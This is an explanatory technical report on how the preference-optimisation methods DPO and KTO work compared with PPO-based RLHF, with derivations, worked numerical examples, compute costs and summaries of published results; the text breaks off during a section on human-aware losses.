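# Off-policy preference optimisation: how DPO and KTO work, and how well they model preferences and generalise

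## Learning from human preferences, and what RLHF costs

Preference optimisation is a late stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgements about which answers are better, instead of giving it answers to copy. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). In RLHF, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. They then repeatedly sample answers from the language model and adjust it so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Two later methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO, 2023) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO, 2024), skip both steps and train the language model directly on a fixed set of judged answers. These answers usually come from another model or an earlier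 version of the one being trained, so researchers call the two methods off-policy.

DPO and KTO take less compute to run than RLHF, but it is less clear whether they capture human preferences as well, or whether what they learn carries over to prompts and answers outside the dataset. DPO aims to optimise the same mathematical objective as RLHF in fewer steps, so this section begins with RLHF.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

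A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues set out in *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of such methods. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens:

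$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\cdot\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_T \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

The symbol π stands for the policy, which is a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers. Each token's probability is below 1 in practice, so each extra token lowers the product. If a model gave each token a probability of 0.8, an answer of 100 tokens would have a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, and one of 200 tokens would have the square of that. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (about −22 for the first answer and −45 for the second). Raw probability is a poor guide to quality, because a long, excellent answer will nearly always have a lower probability than a short, bad one.

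Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the log-probability of each token in them. It gives developers no way to mark an answer as bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its replies. Developers can get the missing signal by showing an annotator two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Rafailov and colleagues note that these judgements are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, many people who could not write a good summary of a court ruling can tell which of two summaries is clearer.

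### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on good answers for the task. All later training starts from the resulting model, and developers keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, as a fixed point of comparison.

Next comes the reward model. Developers sample two answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, and annotators mark one as preferred (chosen) and the other as dispreferred (rejected). To turn these choices into scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward r and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

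$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that answer's chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves these chances unchanged, so a reward of zero has no special meaning. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, then under this model they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, where people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

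The reward model is normally a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Training minimises the average, over all preference pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the dispreferred one. If the reward model puts the preferred answer ahead by 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it puts that answer behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. Minimising this quantity amounts to choosing the rewards under which the annotators' actual choices were most probable.

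In the last stage, developers train the policy to score well without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The expectation is taken over prompts from the dataset and answers sampled from the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, as the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has made some answer 22,000 times more probable than it was under the reference model. The logarithm of that ratio is about 10, so the penalty is about 1, enough to cancel a reward lead of 1. In a 200-token answer, making each token about 5% more probable is enough to produce a 22,000-fold change, so even a modest β constrains the policy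 fairly tightly.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from those answers may produce poor ones that still score well. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

Ordinary gradient training cannot optimise this objective directly, because sampling discrete tokens breaks the chain of derivatives from the reward back to the parameters. Early RLHF mostly used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A separate value model estimates the expected future reward at every token. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than the estimate, lowers the probability of the others, and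 limits how much each update can change the policy. The updated policy generates the answers for the next round.

### What this keeps in memory, and what it computes

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, counted four large networks in PPO and two in DPO. KTO replaces paired judgements with ratings of individual answers as good or bad, and its resource requirements are close to DPO's.

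| | PPO-based RLHF | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | trained | trained | trained |
| Reference model | frozen | frozen | frozen |
| Reward model | frozen (after its own training) | none | none |
| Value model | trained | none | none |
| New answers during training | yes | no | no |
| Judgements | pairs | pairs | single ratings |

Training a network takes far more memory than running a frozen one. A frozen network needs only its parameters and some working space, while a trained one also needs gradients, the optimiser's running averages and the stored intermediate results of each pass. This report has no direct comparison of PPO's and DPO's memory use on identical hardware, but *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) provides a close one. On eight A100 GPUs, standard PPO with its four networks used 41.4 GB per GPU, while a variant with three networks that trained only the policy used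 27.5 GB. DPO can use even less. Lambert points out that the reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model, which halves peak memory.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. By Besta and colleagues' accounting, the backward pass that computes gradients takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Each token therefore needs the equivalent of three forward passes in supervised fine-tuning and four in DPO, which adds the reference model. PPO with four networks of equal size needs nine, plus the computation needed to generate the answer. DPO also processes two answers per prompt where fine-tuning processes one, so it should take a little under three times as long on the same prompts. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), three passes through the data took an estimated 11 hours for supervised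 fine-tuning and 32.6 hours for DPO on a single H100 GPU. This is roughly the expected ratio, although the two runs may not have used equal amounts of text.

PPO takes longer than the amount of arithmetic suggests, because a network must generate an answer one token at a time, though it can evaluate all the tokens of a finished answer at once. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that generating answers took more than 68.4% of RLHF's running time. Uneven answer lengths add to the delay, because much of the hardware idles while the last few answers finish. In a million logged chatbot conversations, the median answer had 378 tokens and the longest 5% had at least 1,373.

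The share depends on how long the answers are and how the system schedules them. For reasoning models limited to 16,000 tokens per answer, *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49% to 58% for a model with 32 billion parameters, trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model.

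Direct timings all show DPO to be faster than PPO, but by very different margins. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a fourteenfold difference in machine time. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO, though the team had not tuned it and thought more effort might have improved it. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how long models of 7 to 8 billion parameters took to reach a 65% win rate on a dialogue task, meaning that a judge preferred their answers to a baseline's in 65% of comparisons. PPO needed 67 GPU-hours, only 40% more than DPO's 48, and two of ten PPO runs crashed or needed a manual restart. The 40% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the carbon emissions the paper reports for both methods are about twice what its own hours and assumptions imply.

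*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a full set of trial DPO runs at different learning rates took about 18 hours for its 32-billion-parameter model, with 64 GPUs per run. Reinforcement learning on the same model took about 5 days, and the team later continued it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That training rewarded correct answers to checkable reasoning problems and involved long answers, so its compute use is a better guide to online training today than to classic RLHF.

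Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe takes 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs, so a method that finishes in an afternoon helps most during development. *Tulu 3* used DPO for most of its preference experiments for this reason. However, timings of DPO training runs leave out the work of generating and judging the answers in the dataset, which has to be done before training begins.

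### On-policy and online are different things

Zhao and colleagues warn that the online/offline and on-policy/off-policy distinctions are related but not identical, though writers often treat them as one. Online training collects new answers and judgements as it goes, while offline training uses a dataset fixed beforehand. Training is on-policy if the current policy wrote the answers, and off-policy if another model, a person or an earlier version of the policy did.

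Textbook PPO is online and on-policy, while DPO on a public dataset of other models' answers is offline and off-policy. The recipe in the original DPO paper falls between the two. Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers in each pair from the reference model and start training from that same model. The dataset is fixed, so training is offline, but the answers are on-policy at the first update and become off-policy as the policy changes. For public datasets whose source model is unavailable, they recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so that the reference model more closely resembles the model that produced the data.

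Online training can also be partly off-policy. To keep their hardware busy, some PPO systems update the policy on answers it generated several updates earlier. In *OPPO* (2025), a delay of five steps slowed learning and left the final model worse, so older answers can harm training even when a reward model is continually scoring new ones.

A middle course is to train with DPO, sample new answers from the improved model, have a reward model judge them, and train again. *Less is More* (2025) gives an idea of the time involved for a model of 8 billion parameters on four A100 GPUs. Generating five answers to each of 20,000 prompts took about 1.5 hours and scoring them took about 2 hours, while an ordinary DPO run on a standard dataset took about 9 hours. Developers also use "on-policy data" more loosely, for a fixed dataset in which some answers came from the model they are about to train.

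### Three questions about a trained model

The easiest test of a preference optimisation method is whether the trained model scores the preferred answer above the other on its own training pairs. This test is also the least informative, since a large model can memorise labels. A harder test is whether the model still picks the preferred answer on pairs it has never seen, especially when the prompts or the sources of the answers have changed. A third test is the quality of what the model writes, which is what users care about.

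A policy that ranks answers correctly may still generate poor ones. It can assign the better of two given answers a thousand times the probability of the worse and still almost never generate either, because nearly all of its probability lies on other answers.

Researchers usually evaluate written answers by win rate, which is how often a person or another language model prefers them to a baseline's answers. A win rate of 50% means parity with the baseline, so the figure means little unless the reader knows the baseline. It also depends on the judge's preferences, and both people and language models tend to favour longer answers. Lambert describes how models tuned for chat rose in automatic rankings partly by giving longer answers, until evaluations such as AlpacaEval began correcting for length.

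Even in RLHF, where an explicit reward model steers the training, a reward model that ranks responses better does not always train a policy that writes better. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained four reward models, tested each on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, and then used each to train a policy with PPO. The weakest reward model scored 61.0 on RewardBench and the strongest scored 79.8. Across 11 tests, the policy trained with the weakest averaged 62.2, and the policy trained with the strongest averaged 61.6.

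## How DPO works and what its first experiments found

The last stage of RLHF finds its policy by trial and error. In principle this search is unnecessary, because a short formula gives the exact policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Researchers knew this formula before 2023 but could not compute with it for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy, which let them train the policy directly on preference pairs.

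### The best policy under the RLHF objective

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, so the reference model produces the best answer least often. Let β, the strength of the KL penalty, be 0.5.

If only reward mattered, the best policy would always answer A. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that even a perfect reward model would not prevent it, since any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average reward. With a KL penalty, a policy that always answers A still gets a reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.2), or 1.61. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.80, which leaves a net score of just under 0.20. The unchanged reference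 model scores 0.20 with no penalty, so always answering A gains nothing. The best policy lies between the two.

To find it, write the objective for one prompt as an average over the policy's own answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Maximising this is the same as minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into the logarithm of π divided by π_ref·exp(r/β). That would be a KL divergence between the policy and the quantity in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it a proper probability distribution:

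$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

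| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| exp(reward/β) | 7.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best policy (previous row ÷ 2.28) | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

This policy has an average reward of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.24, for a net score of 0.41. B and C keep their original ratio of 5 to 3 because their rewards are equal. A smaller β would move the policy further, and a larger β would move it less. At β = 0.1 the best policy answers A more than 99.9% of the time, and at β = 5 it does so only 23% of the time.

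Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, where the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. On this interpretation, the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and variety because it makes the target a distribution over answers rather than a single best answer.

The calculation takes a minute with three answers, but it is impossible with a real language model because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens.

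### From the policy back to the reward

Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing Z(x) by solving the same formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which measures how much more (or less) probable an answer is under the policy than under the reference model. In the example, A's implicit reward is 0.5 × log(0.65/0.2), or 0.59, and B's is 0.5 × log(0.22/0.5), or −0.41. Each is 0.41 lower than the true reward. This gap is β log Z(x), which is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the implicit rewards of A and B differ by exactly 1, as their true rewards do.

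Differences are all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. When the expression for the reward goes into that model, β log Z(x) appears once for each answer and cancels. Only the implicit rewards, written r̂, remain:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

For A against B, this is σ(1), or 73%, the same probability that the true rewards give. The best policy and the reference model together are enough to calculate how likely people are to choose one answer over another.

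The remaining step is to replace the unknown best policy with a trainable one, π_θ, and adjust its parameters θ until the annotators' actual choices are as probable as possible. The implicit reward now compares π_θ with the reference model, and the DPO loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

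This is the loss that trains the reward model in RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. Computing it for each pair requires the log-probabilities of both answers under both the policy and the reference model. No sampling is needed, and the gradient is exact. Lambert notes that DPO fits a reward model whose best policy is immediately available, though people often misunderstand it as a way to skip reward learning.

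Writing the reward in this form does not limit which preferences the method can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference model gives every answer some probability, then for any reward function there is exactly one function of the form β log(π/π_ref) that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. That amount does not change the predicted preferences or the best policy. The same derivation works for rankings of three or more answers. However, the derivation describes the RLHF optimum, and reaching that optimum from a finite dataset requires further conditions, including good coverage of the answers that the policy might produce.

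*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several other methods from the same period as DPO that also avoid reinforcement learning, including SLiC-HF and RRHF. SLiC-HF raises the log-probability of the preferred answer until it exceeds that of the rejected answer by a fixed margin, and adds a term for imitating good answers. RRHF trains on ranked lists of answers but still uses a reward model to rank them. Neither loss contains a reference model, so neither is derived directly from the RLHF objective, as DPO's loss is.

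### What a training step does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one. The weight σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) scales the step, and it is largest when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. For example, the weight is 0.88 when the dispreferred answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 when it is lower by 2.

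At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero, every pair has a weight of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that many annotators compare A with B from the example, and 73% choose A. A gains probability at first because more pairs favour it. As A's implicit reward rises above B's, the weight of each pair that favours A falls and the weight of each pair that favours B rises. When the difference between the implicit rewards reaches 1, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, which offsets the 73-to-27 split in the number of pairs. The difference then stays at 1, which is also the difference between the true rewards.

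Training can fail without the weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss, called unlikelihood, that raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of dispreferred ones with equal force throughout. On the summarisation task, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times in its summaries. A log-probability can fall without limit, so training can always reduce this loss by making dispreferred answers less likely, even after the model has stopped producing them. In DPO, the weight shrinks towards zero as the gap between the preferred and dispreferred answers widens.

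### How the reference model limits the result

The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, so it can be higher for A than for B even while the policy still gives B a higher probability. Suppose training has moved the example policy's probabilities from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. A's implicit reward is now 0.20 and B's is −0.05. The implicit rewards rank the pair correctly, but the model would still generate B 1.5 times as often as A.

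More training would fix this particular case, but not every case. Dividing the best policy's probability for A by its probability for B removes Z(x) and gives a formula that Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state for both DPO and RLHF:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

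Here α is the share of people who prefer y_w. The best policy's odds equal the reference odds times the human preference odds raised to the power 1/β. In the example, the reference odds of A over B are 0.4. The human preference odds are 2.72 (73% against 27%), which gives 7.39 when squared. Multiplying 0.4 by 7.39 gives 2.96, which matches 0.65 divided by 0.22.

Suppose the reference model had been worse and had given A a probability of 0.05, B 0.50 and C 0.45. The reference odds of A over B would be 0.1, and the best policy's odds would be 0.74. That policy would answer A 28% of the time and B 38% of the time. Even a model that optimised the objective perfectly, on unlimited and accurate data, would still give the wrong answer B more often than A.

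The effect can be far larger for whole answers, whose probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude. If a preferred answer has 200 tokens, a dispreferred one has 100, and the reference model gives every token a probability of 0.8, the reference odds are about 5 billion to 1 against the preferred answer. At β = 0.1 the formula raises the human odds to the tenth power, but more than 90% of people must still favour the preferred answer for it to become the more probable of the two.

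Lowering β gives human preference more weight relative to the reference model, but this improves results only up to a point. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two models of 7 billion parameters at several values of β. They tested them on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The model based on Mistral 7B scored 7.6% before DPO, 14.0% at β = 0.1 and 16.3% at β = 0.01, then fell to 12.4% at β = 0.005. Tulu 2 scored 8.5% before DPO, peaked at 10.5% at β = 0.02 and fell to 7.9% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.005 its output degenerated. The best β differed between the two models even though they were the same size and trained on the same data.

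The reference model also affects how quickly DPO corrects a mistake. Chen and colleagues calculate how low the loss on a pair must fall before the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability. For A and B with the original reference probabilities, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.49, and it has to fall further if the reference model favours the wrong answer more strongly. The gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so the pair has less effect on training even while the policy still orders it wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1 and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability 3 lower than the other answer's. Once the policy has narrowed that gap to 1, the weight on the pair is only 0.12, whereas a loss without a reference model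 would give it a weight of 0.73.

Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues studied UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of about 61,000 training pairs, with three reference models. Even the strongest, which had already gone through preference training, gave the dispreferred answer a higher probability in around 45% of pairs. Part of this is due to length, since they compared the probabilities of whole answers. The reference model's pull is also not always harmful. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes ranks the answers differently from the label because the label is wrong, and that pushing harder on those pairs may amplify the error.

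### The first test: reward against distance

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task in which they knew the true reward, which came from an existing sentiment classifier. GPT-2 large received the first two to eight tokens of a film review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. After supervised fine-tuning on reviews, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs from each set, which made 150,000 pairs.

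A method can always gain reward by moving further from the reference model, so the team compared the reward each method achieved at the same KL divergence. They made 22 training runs, varying β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target KL divergence from 3 to 12 for PPO, and tested each model every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating both ordinary PPO and a version of PPO that had access to the classifier's true scores. The team ran two implementations of that version, one off-the-shelf and one of their own that normalised the rewards and had better-tuned settings.

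DPO's win over PPO with true rewards is mainly evidence of how far PPO fell short of the optimum. No policy can earn more reward at a given KL divergence than the exact solution to the RLHF objective, and PPO was optimising that objective with perfect information about the reward. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO fell short because β log Z(x) varies from prompt to prompt, which can make a reinforcement learning method's updates very noisy unless it subtracts an estimate of that quantity from the reward. PPO can use a value model to make the estimate, but the value model is hard to train. DPO needs no estimate because the quantity cancels.

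### Summaries and dialogue

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. The team used an existing set of human judgements about summaries that a similar but not identical model had written, so the data were slightly off-policy from the start. DPO and PPO both began from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was the largest model in the paper. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with ones that people had written.

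DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always chose the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, where sampling is more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve results. The team barely tuned DPO. They set β to 0.5 for this task and 0.1 elsewhere, and used a learning rate of one millionth, a twentieth of the rate that Yuan and colleagues use for supervised fine-tuning. According to Lambert, other developers needed several months to find suitable data and such surprisingly low learning rates, and the first popular model trained with DPO appeared in October 2023, five months after the paper.

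To check GPT-4's judgements, 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a technical background, compared summaries from each of three systems with summaries from PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important points, and the concise prompt asked which did so without including irrelevant detail.

| Win rate against PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
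|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, with a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 percentage points, based on 272 judgements of 150 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people on individual DPO comparisons about as often as people agreed with one another (67% with the concise prompt, against 65%). But GPT-4 favoured DPO with the concise prompt and PPO with the simple one, under which it tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The team therefore used the concise prompt for their main results. Changing the prompt shifted DPO's win rate by 7 points, more than its 4-point lead over PPO in the main test.

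For dialogue, the team trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on a public dataset of 170,000 conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred replies. They then used GPT-4 to compare each method's replies with the preferred replies in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies.

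The experiment did not include a working PPO model. The team tested a public one with 6 billion parameters but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. As a rough substitute, they used best-of-128 sampling, in which the fine-tuned model writes 128 replies and a reward model picks one. DPO matched or slightly exceeded this baseline, a good result for a method that writes only one reply. However, the direct comparison with PPO is limited to sentiment and summaries. Most later studies, some with better-tuned PPO, have found that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO.

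The published dialogue samples also show the limits of GPT-4 as a judge. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The preferred reply in the dataset was "11", which GPT-4 chose and described as accurate.

### News articles as new inputs

All of these tests used prompts of the same kind as the training data. Rafailov and colleagues then had the models trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. GPT-4 compared their summaries with the reference summaries in the news dataset. DPO won 36% of comparisons at temperature 0 and PPO won 26%. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%.

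DPO's lead over PPO was wider on news than on Reddit, even though PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without human judgements. Both methods lost most of their comparisons on news, but the fall in win rate from around 60% does not measure how much skill they lost, because the summaries they were compared against came from a different source. The test also covers only one change of subject matter, on the same task, and one model trained with each method.

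Rafailov and colleagues called the result initial evidence that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO, and said the question needed more comprehensive study. They evaluated the text the models generated, but did not report how often the implicit reward was higher for the better answer in unseen pairs. They left open how a DPO policy generalises beyond its training distribution, compared with learning from an explicit reward model. They also asked whether DPO could use prompts without human judgements by having the policy label its own answers, and whether a slight decline in the dialogue win rate late in training reflected over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

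## How KTO learns from single ratings, and other changes to the loss

DPO can learn only from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Much of the feedback people give in ordinary use is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which is cheaper and quicker to collect than a comparison. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a loss for these single ratings, based on a theory of how people judge gains and losses. They expected the ratings to be a weaker signal than comparisons, but hoped that having more data would compensate.

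### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people who face uncertain outcomes often do not choose the option with the highest expected value. In their 1992 formula, the subjective value v of an outcome z depends on d = z − z₀, the gain or loss relative to a reference point z₀:

$$v = d^{\alpha}\ \text{ for gains } (d \ge 0), \qquad v = -\lambda\,|d|^{\alpha}\ \text{ for losses } (d < 0)$$

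In experiments with monetary gambles, the median participant had an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25. If the reference point is zero, a gain of $100 has a value of 58 and a loss of $100 a value of −129. This larger response to losses is called loss aversion. Doubling the gain to $200 raises its value by only 84%, because sensitivity diminishes with distance from the reference point. With these parameters, a person would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain were at least about $251.

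Prospect theory also describes how people misjudge probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave that part out because users never see the full range of answers that a model might have given.

### The KTO loss

KTO replaces the sum of money with the log-ratio of an answer, which measures how much more probable the policy has made it than the reference model did:

$$h(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

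The implicit reward in DPO is β times this quantity. The value of an answer depends on its label:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x,y)-z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0-h(x,y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of λ_y − v(x,y) over the dataset, where λ_y is λ_D for outputs labelled desirable and λ_U for those labelled undesirable. KTO replaces the power curve with the logistic function σ because the curve's exponent made optimisation numerically unstable. The logistic function keeps the diminishing sensitivity, since it is steepest at the reference point and flattens in both directions.

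Suppose β is 0.1, z₀ is 2, both λs are 1 and an answer has a log-ratio of 5, so the policy has made it about 150 times more probable. The logistic function's input is 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3. If people rated the answer desirable, its value is 0.57 and its loss is 0.43; if they rated it undesirable, these two numbers swap. Training can reduce the loss by raising the answer's probability in the first case and lowering it in the second.

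A larger β makes the curve flatten sooner. At β = 1 the same desirable answer would already have a value of 0.95, and raising its probability further would add almost nothing. In practice β therefore limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, much as it does in DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.1 in most cases, and up to 0.5 when the reference model is already very good.

The two λs set how much weight desirable and undesirable examples get. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. When there are more examples of one kind than the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing the λs so that the desirable examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. This advice favours desirable examples, the opposite of loss aversion,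 presumably because good answers raise most benchmark scores more than bad answers lower them. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving undesirable examples more weight.

### Estimating the reference point

In principle, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. A desirable answer then counts as a gain only if the policy has raised its probability more than that of a typical answer. If training just raises the log-ratios of all answers, z₀ rises too and the loss does not improve.

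Calculating this average would require sampling from the policy, the slow step that offline methods are meant to avoid. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt, and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If four such pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1, 4 and 2, the estimate is 2. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero, because a KL divergence cannot be negative. Computing the estimate requires one additional forward pass, and all examples in the batch share it. Training treats z₀ as a constant, so it affects the size of each example's update but not its direction.

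The estimate is biased because it uses answers from the dataset rather than the policy, and those answers respond to other prompts. Replacing negative averages with zero pushes it upwards. It can also be too low, since a policy that has learned to avoid a bad answer may give it a low probability after any prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose mismatched answers over matching ones because annotators often picked the matching ones as clear examples of good or bad writing, which gives them unusually large log-ratios. They also argue that people's reference points are biased towards whatever they have judged recently. They say developers can skip the estimate and set z₀ to zero if the reference model has already trained on the same desirable answers.

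### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a wider family that they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs to it if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[a_{x,y}\,v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r_\theta(x,Y')]\big)\Big]+C$$

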